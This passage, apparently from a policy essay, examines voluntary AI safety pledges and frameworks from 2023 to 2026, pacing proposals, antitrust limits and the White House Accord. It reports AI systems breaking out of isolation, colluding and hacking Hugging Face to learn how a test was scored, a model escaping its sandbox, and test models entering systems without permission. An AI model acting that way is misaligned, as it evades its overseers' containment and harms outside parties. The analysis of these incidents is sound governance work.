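The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Inflection's score supports this and suggests that being one of the largest developers mattered more than signing early. Inflection signed in July but scored only 37 percent, while the other six July signatories, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, averaged 74 percent.

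Wang and colleagues found that companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The second-lowest average, 34 percent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared unpublished information with the government, or that they had tested for every risk on the White House's list. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. The score for labelling images and sound was 92 percent, but this includes companies whose models produce neither and which received the marks automatically. The eight companies whose models do produce them scored 84 percent.

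A low score does not prove that a developer broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. A developer has its own reasons to prevent theft, for example, and may keep its defences secret. Other scores are generous. Meta received the mark for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

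The larger problem is that this study, unlike King and Lenox's study of chemical companies, has no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that did not sign. It therefore shows how the signatories behaved but not whether signing changed their behaviour.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, is a more recent scorecard that covers safety practices in general. Experts graded nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek failed, although xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments. The grades are the opinions of reviewers chosen by a nonprofit that exists to reduce large-scale risks, and another panel might grade less harshly. Still, as with Responsible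 Care, signing was weak evidence that a company was careful.

### Frameworks that tell a company when to stop

In 2023, METR, the testing organisation, proposed the kind of safety framework later promised at Seoul, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. Under such a framework, the developer names a dangerous capability in advance, tests each new model for it, and commits to stronger safeguards if the model has it.

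Anthropic's policy required safeguards called ASL-3 if tests showed that a model could give serious help with a biological weapon to someone with an undergraduate science degree. These safeguards include filters that scan questions and answers for weapons content, as well as tighter protection of the model's weights. If the company couldn't put them in place, it was supposed to stop training or releasing such models. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

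Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. METR compared three policies in August 2024. Its December 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covered twelve, of which nine included conditions for halting a release and eight included conditions for halting development.

This is the best evidence in AI for a voluntary race to the top, though it is not clear how much Anthropic's example contributed. OpenAI adopted its framework in 2023, before any government had asked for one at Seoul, so it may well have been responding to a competitor. But METR was also promoting the idea, and most of the later adopters had promised governments that they would publish a framework. By December 2025, well after the deadline, only ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had a framework on METR's list. METR's *Frontier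 AI Safety Policies* names Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among those that had published none.

The frameworks also differ in what they cover, despite their shared name. Cohere's deals mainly with harms such as malware and illegal discrimination, and contains little about catastrophe.

A company that writes its own rules can loosen them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its website. One round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the added risk minimal and extended the deadline to six months so that staff would not have to rush. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security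 standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. Both changes may have been sensible, but neither needed outside approval.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to account for competitors' actions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." The *Preparedness Framework* itself explains that such a release would increase the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

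Under its own conditions, OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release only after it rigorously confirms that the release has happened and then judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

In Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), the AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that none of the company's safety promises was "carved in stone". Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, saw an accelerating race to the bottom. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a different change, the end of required safety tests for fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). But he was glad that the company had updated the framework at all, since nothing strictly required it to. Other experts praised the framework's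 clearer risk categories.

The conditions are better than letting a company lower its safeguards silently, because they give rivals and the public notice. But once a careless developer has released a dangerous system, any single company that lowers its own safeguards adds only a little to the risk, so five companies could each meet the condition on added risk and together add a lot. If every careful developer adopted the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards towards those of the least careful developer, as long as they stayed above that level. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

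One can defend the clause as a conditional strategy, like those that sustain truces in repeated games. But the prospect of OpenAI skipping some safeguards in response may not deter a lagging company that hopes to catch up by skipping its own.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In its earlier policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate protection was in place. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and separated what the company would do regardless of what others did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures, which were more demanding, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

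Anthropic's main reason was the dilemma in the payoff tables. It argued that if one developer paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

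One of Anthropic's two further reasons was that a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed for more advanced models. For example, the security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers would probably require help from government agencies.

It had also turned out to be hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its case was weak because it was uncertain itself. Its experience suggests that an artificial danger threshold does little to help rivals cooperate if nobody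 can tell when a model has crossed it.

A company also has an incentive to interpret a vague threshold in its own favour if crossing it would bring new obligations. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, defined as the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on subjective judgements. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

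Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with three promises that depend on its competitors. The first two apply only to models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
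| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To match or exceed those safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The second promise is a sound strategy for an assurance game, but it requires strong evidence about every such competitor, which is harder to get the more of them there are. The table also leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a pause would hurt the company most and perhaps be most valuable to everyone else. In that case, only Anthropic's unconditional promises apply, such as keeping its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

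Many outsiders saw the revision as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi asked, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, were also critical at first in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They feared that Anthropic would become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would use the change as an excuse. They argued that a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that if the company believed only collective action could work, it should press harder for regulation.

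Williams and Freund came to see Anthropic's revision more favourably, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. Its promise to do so had always had an exception, which in the 2023 version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted its own clause six months later, so the exception for careless rivals may have spread between companies as the frameworks did. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, and they valued the new risk reports, which also cover some models that the company uses only internally. But Anthropic still largely assesses itself, because the reports require outside review only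 in narrow circumstances.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company is free to do so, and a few did slow down later in the year, but this freedom does not assure rivals that a company will pause.

### More documents, no brake

The best-supported effect of the pledges is a change in what companies publish. No developer had a safety framework before September 2023, and twelve had one by the end of 2025, including most of the leading American companies. Companies are less dependable in publishing information about particular models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Goldman and Kahn that developers were releasing models well before the documents they had promised, or without them.

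The pledges also gave companies and governments a shared vocabulary. Nine of the twelve frameworks METR compared include capability thresholds, and legislators in California and Europe later used the same concept in binding rules. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate document to meet those legal duties, while keeping its own framework as the foundation. To this extent, consultation prepared the way for law rather than replacing it, as Askell and colleagues had hoped.

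The pledges' effect on testing and safeguards is harder to judge. Anthropic credits its policy with leading it to build better filters against weapons questions, and says that some other companies have since built similar ones. The company was well placed to know, but it had an interest in a favourable account, and fear of lawsuits or bad publicity might have led it to build the same filters without the policy. Anthropic also says that it added the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. Its policy therefore worked where safety was fairly inexpensive, as one would expect of a promise with no penalty for breaking it.

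There is no sign that the pledges slowed AI development. The White House commitments were not meant to, and the Seoul commitments and the frameworks were meant to only in extreme cases. Anthropic's review of its first two and a half years under the policy mentions stronger safeguards and other companies imitating it, but no pause. Perhaps no model in those years was dangerous enough to require one, in which case companies began to withdraw the promise to pause before it was tested. According to Axios, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that all four also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

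## Companies that slowed themselves in late 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done it mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

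Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treated the attack as a warning to the whole industry. He thought that more capable agents that behaved just as badly could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier developer to act as if the attack had been its own failure. Nuclear utilities had not done this before the Three Mile Island accident, and nobody had passed on the lesson of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

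Amodei's other reason was his worry that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI, could move faster than people can understand and control the results. AI had been doing much more of this work since about the summer.

### The case for pacing

People proposed a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks it made little sense then because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Trying to make them safe, he writes, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

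The comparison with bacteria could also count against slowing down in 2026. If researchers learn most from the most capable models, delaying those models also delays some safety research. In a few years, the models of 2026 may look just as primitive. Amodei's argument holds only if current models already show the most important faults. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence that they do.

In July, according to The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 AI workers had already signed a letter asking the American government to help pace AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. One signatory, Dean Ball, wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown from the pace they expected AI progress to reach, to one "still much faster than even today's rate".

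Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of others.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
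- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Microsoft's Satya Nadella was among the industry leaders who supported the plan within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most developers their chips, disagreed, and officials in Washington then called it a hoax.

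### Leading by example

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November. He explains that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic on the theory that a company can start a race to the top by building AI carefully and succeeding commercially, because its rivals then have to compete with it for staff, customers and good publicity.

Amodei gives an example from recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

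Competition could plausibly improve safety in this way, and the spread of safety frameworks after 2023 fits that account. But the evidence on recruitment is Amodei's own recollection, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice that had little to do with their decision. This kind of competition also works best for practices that applicants can see and rivals can easily copy. A rival can publish a similar framework in a few months, but copying a delay means giving up sales or a place in the race.

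Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the theory. A company has the most influence on its rivals when it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. He considers Anthropic's standard of safety far too low to justify this trade-off. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can raise its rivals' standards from second place, though less powerfully. If so, the case for leading depends on whether the extra influence on safety outweighs the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

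### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone

OpenAI was the first to slow down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In November, OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. This may have been a continuation of the August pause or a second one.

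At least one competitor, Meta, did not follow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's announcement with Mark Zuckerberg's view that the real danger is a few companies controlling AI. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Sam Altman talked to OpenAI's staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. He has also taken them through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. In *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, The Information expected OpenAI to find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

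Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators after the September essay, and the White House accord signed that month recommended similar access across the industry. In November the company announced several more steps. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

| What Anthropic did | How long it lasts | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each new model that advances the frontier out of research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training | Use the new model for safety and security work, and older models for anything |
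| Delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Improve and use the models it already has |
| Stop the general release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Use new models internally |
| Move more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, after dozens had already moved | Not fixed | Continue capabilities research with the staff who remain |

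The 14-day wait is a small start on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and the gap between that and 14 days gives a rough idea of how far one company will go without its rivals. A company that trains a frontier model every four months would lose the new model's help for about an eighth of the time under Anthropic's rule, and for between half and three-quarters of the time under his proposed law. It could continue its research with the previous model, so it would lose only the difference between the two. That difference grows as models become better at research, which would make the wait both more useful and more of a burden. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

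The pretraining delay is the bigger sacrifice. Amodei called it "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He said Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend), and that no incident had prompted the decision. If safety has not improved enough by January, the company will extend the delay.

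Anthropic's February policy had not required the delay, so the company did more than it had promised. But rivals could not have predicted the delay from the policy, so they could not have planned their own restraint around it.

### Little sign of a slower race

Nobody can yet see the full effect of these decisions. A model reaches customers months after its pretraining starts, so delaying that start from November 2026 to January could not affect release dates before 2027. Outsiders can more easily observe the hold on general releases, but Anthropic announced it only at the end of November.

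Evidence from the autumn suggests that AI development was still accelerating. In November, METR published a review of Anthropic based on internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers thought that much of the speedup came from AI's own help. A company that doubled its speed but stopped work for six weeks of the year would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as before.

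OpenAI also reported faster progress in pretraining during 2026, despite its pause. Its existing products stayed on the market during the pause. By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and Siddiqui reports that demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. When a company is that short of computing power, pausing the training of one model can free chips for paying customers, so the company gives up less by pausing.

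None of this shows what would have happened without the delays. Progress might have been even faster, and the companies did at least gain time for security work. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, but this is the company's own count of fixes and doesn't measure the level of danger.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. The company had listed them on 19 November, after raising $81 billion. The rise suggests that a listed developer can announce a delay of that length without a shareholder backlash, although many people expect investors to punish restraint. One day's trading cannot show that shareholders rewarded the company for caution, since prices move for many reasons and the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before.

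### Whose interest a slowdown serves

The communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks the government should use its existing powers to hold AI companies liable for harm, and that an industry should not design its own supervision.

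Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf objects that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and can impose severe fines. He also questions who will pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that while working beside Anthropic's staff will sooner or later apply for jobs there. If the company's own backers pay them equally well, they are hardly independent. Karpf expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to check the fraudulent energy company Enron, more than bank supervisors. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

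METR's November review partly answers Karpf's concerns. Anthropic gave METR enough access to learn that the company was speeding up, and METR published the finding while Anthropic's head was calling for a slowdown. Evaluators can therefore provide information even if they cannot stop anything. But the Peach Bottom nuclear plant closed only when the NRC ordered it to, which supports Karpf on enforcement. Boeing's delegated employees also stayed silent, which supports his worry about who pays evaluators.

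Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less convincing. In September Amodei had already asked governments to require embedded evaluators, and by November he was proposing five principles for legislation, including a power to block training.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) questioned whether the November delay was real, asking whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose such a trick. That reply would be stronger if embedded evaluators had confirmed what the company would otherwise have trained, and when.

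A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. If its leaders think that powerful AI has an 80 percent chance of going well with Anthropic in front, and a 60 percent chance with someone else in front, stopping alone would be a bad bet. The argument is valid, but any developer can make it. If OpenAI's leaders believe the same about their own company, each company has a reason to continue because it distrusts the other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this kind of enmity makes disaster more likely.

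In October, Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. His advice conflicts with Amodei's theory that careful staff improve a company by joining it, though both men think skilled staff can put pressure on companies. There is some evidence that leaving works. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI became more cautious in September after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, and after the disclosures about its agents. But resignations also leave fewer people inside to object to the next decision.

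A slowdown's benefit to the companies proposing it is not a reason to reject it. In models of repeated races, a truce lasts only because each side gains from it. The companies' self-interest is more concerning when the proposal would keep the current leaders ahead, or when they could abandon it as soon as they fell behind.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on a capability limit that none would pass until they could monitor their models well enough. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that the limit could depend partly on perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text.

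OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, measured on private computer code that it keeps out of training. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct next fragment a probability of e^−0.99, or 37 percent. The scores in the table come from *OpenAI又想叫暂停* ("OpenAI wants to call a pause again"), a Chinese article by 苏 (2026).

| Log perplexity | Typical probability of the correct fragment | What models could do |
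|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Begin to reason effectively in written steps |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solve one difficult mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Pachocki expects new abilities that nobody can yet foresee |

Pachocki wants to watch the score because it changes little compared with ability. Developers can also read it before the later stages of training, which gives them early warning.

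Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They argued that without common rules, careful developers fall behind. OpenAI's own pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and the company had no reliable way to know whether its rivals were meeting the same standard.

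Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. The Seoul commitments had the same gaps two and a half years earlier. A common measure would still be better than letting each company invent its own threshold.

Perplexity is unlikely to work as a common measure. In a 4 December reply, described in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan posted his company's scores but warned that nobody can compare them with OpenAI's, because each company tests its models on its own code. A ceiling also gives developers a reason to look less capable than they are. A company that marks its own test could do this by choosing code that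 is harder to predict.

A neutral tester with its own secret text might solve that problem, but Kaplan had a more serious objection. Perplexity measures pretraining, and developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same score, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. If developers agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. His post also called for evaluators embedded in the companies. A workable limit would probably need several measures and an outsider to apply them.

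### What competition law allows

Even if the companies settled on a measure, American law might forbid them to agree on a limit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between businesses that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. But they normally skip this step and condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, because these are so likely to be harmful. A joint promise to delay new models looks like an agreement to restrict output, even if the motive is good.

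*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers would pause when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause.

| How the pause comes about | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| A developer decides to pause by itself | Little |
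| Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails | Considerable, because a court may treat it as a restriction of output |
| Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure, even at a rival | Still present, but independent and objective tests give the companies an argument for the rule of reason |
| A law requires every developer to pause | None under competition law |

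Courts have also refused to treat rivals as conspirators merely because each watches the others and adapts to what they do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can pace each other this way, by observing each other's progress without a contract. If one developer announced a delay and another then independently decided to delay too, both would probably be acting legally. But they may need to talk to reach that outcome, and any understanding they came to could itself be an illegal agreement. Consultation is therefore legally riskiest when it concerns whether to delay, which is the subject on which the models suggest it would help most.

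Antitrust law leaves more room for cooperation on safety itself. Companies can run joint tests, report incidents to one another and develop technical standards, and a court would usually judge such projects by the rule of reason. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Companies still have to be careful with commercially sensitive information, such as prices or details of unreleased products, which can include useful safety information about an unreleased model.

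A friendly administration could not remove the risk by promising not to sue, because state attorneys general and private companies can also bring cases. Felstead suggests that Congress could adapt existing laws that protect joint research and information sharing, or that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on what they consider acceptable. Guidance would be quicker, but only legislation could bind the states and private companies.

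Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most effective forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law was a real obstacle to coordination, but it left every developer free to pause alone and would not apply to a pause that the government required.

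## The White House Accord of September 2026

In 2026 the American government asked companies for promises instead of requiring a pause. On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which some sources call the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Despite its name, the accord also covers AI that is not superhuman. Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

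The signing followed a run of incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and similar disclosures by Meta and OpenAI. Under the accord, companies that train and release frontier models should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what each model can do and how well aligned it is, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems nobody meant them to enter.
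- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the faults they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text leaves open the possibility that these measures will become law, but the companies committed to act without waiting for legislation.

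The outside auditor is the main improvement over the White House commitments of 2023, which did not specify who would check the companies. However, Amazon and Microsoft signed those commitments but not the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts the statement by Trump's adviser David Sacks that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety with Amodei's comment that the accord was only "a start".

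### From signatures to deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, is a vice chair. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), its job is to put the accord into practice, and Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety standards. Such a body would resemble INPO, the nuclear operators' inspectorate, but it would not be backed, as INPO is, by a regulator that can close a plant.

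The task force acted before it had a charter. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces its first action to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports or a failure to take responsibility. But they had no new rules to back the warning, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

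On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and how to keep models under control. One of its vice chairs is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to the White House, the task force did not discuss any new laws at the meeting.

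The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the six companies agreed on dates with the task force. (Reports of that meeting list SpaceX instead of xAI; Elon Musk runs both.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the terms that the White House published:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
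| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

News reports disagree about whether these dates are legally binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding deadlines" and credits the news site Semafor. But Semafor called them "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so "binding" seems to be LaCasse's paraphrase. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move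 puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) also describes the accord as voluntary. The dates are official because the White House published them, but no law obliges a company to meet them.

The dates still make the accord easier to check than most earlier pledges. On 1 January 2027 anyone can ask a company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be embarrassing. Ferguson's agency can punish a company for deceiving consumers, but the companies made these promises to the president, so a case over breaking them would probably be hard to bring unless the company had also advertised them.

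According to IT Home, a Chinese technology site, the companies and the government have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the internal controls must monitor. Each company sets its own minimum standards, which are due a month after the auditor is, so the auditor may at first have little to audit against. The published terms set no deadline for the auditor to finish and give the auditor no power to hold back a model.

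The accord also states no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Nvidia, a signatory that sells chips to most of the others, could in principle refuse to serve such a company, but the accord does not give it that role.

### A model of the pressure to race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how the accord would affect the speed of the race. In the model, three developers each give 5 percent of their computing power to safety research and divide the rest between capabilities research and customers. Each developer chooses its capabilities share and keeps it constant throughout a dangerous period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

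Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower developer knows more when it reaches each stage, but it also spends longer at each stage with a system that might escape control. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^−*H*. The "value of a month" is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces *H*, so a value of 8 percent means that *H* falls by 0.08.

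A catastrophe at any developer would ruin all three. If there is none, each keeps a basic stake, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving earlier than the others improves a developer's odds. Each developer slows down only while the value of a month is above a hurdle, which has three parts:

- **Discounting.** Profits that arrive a month later are worth 0.25 percent less, so a month of delay has to reduce *H* by at least 0.25 percent to be worthwhile, even if there is no race.
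- **Harm to others.** Each developer counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, which is a third of what the three would lose together. The reduction in *H* must therefore be three times as large to persuade it to wait. This adds 0.5 percent.
- **The contest for the prize.** A month's delay also lowers a developer's odds of winning, which costs it another 2.5 percent. Because it counts only a third of the harm, this cost is tripled as well and adds 7.5 percent.

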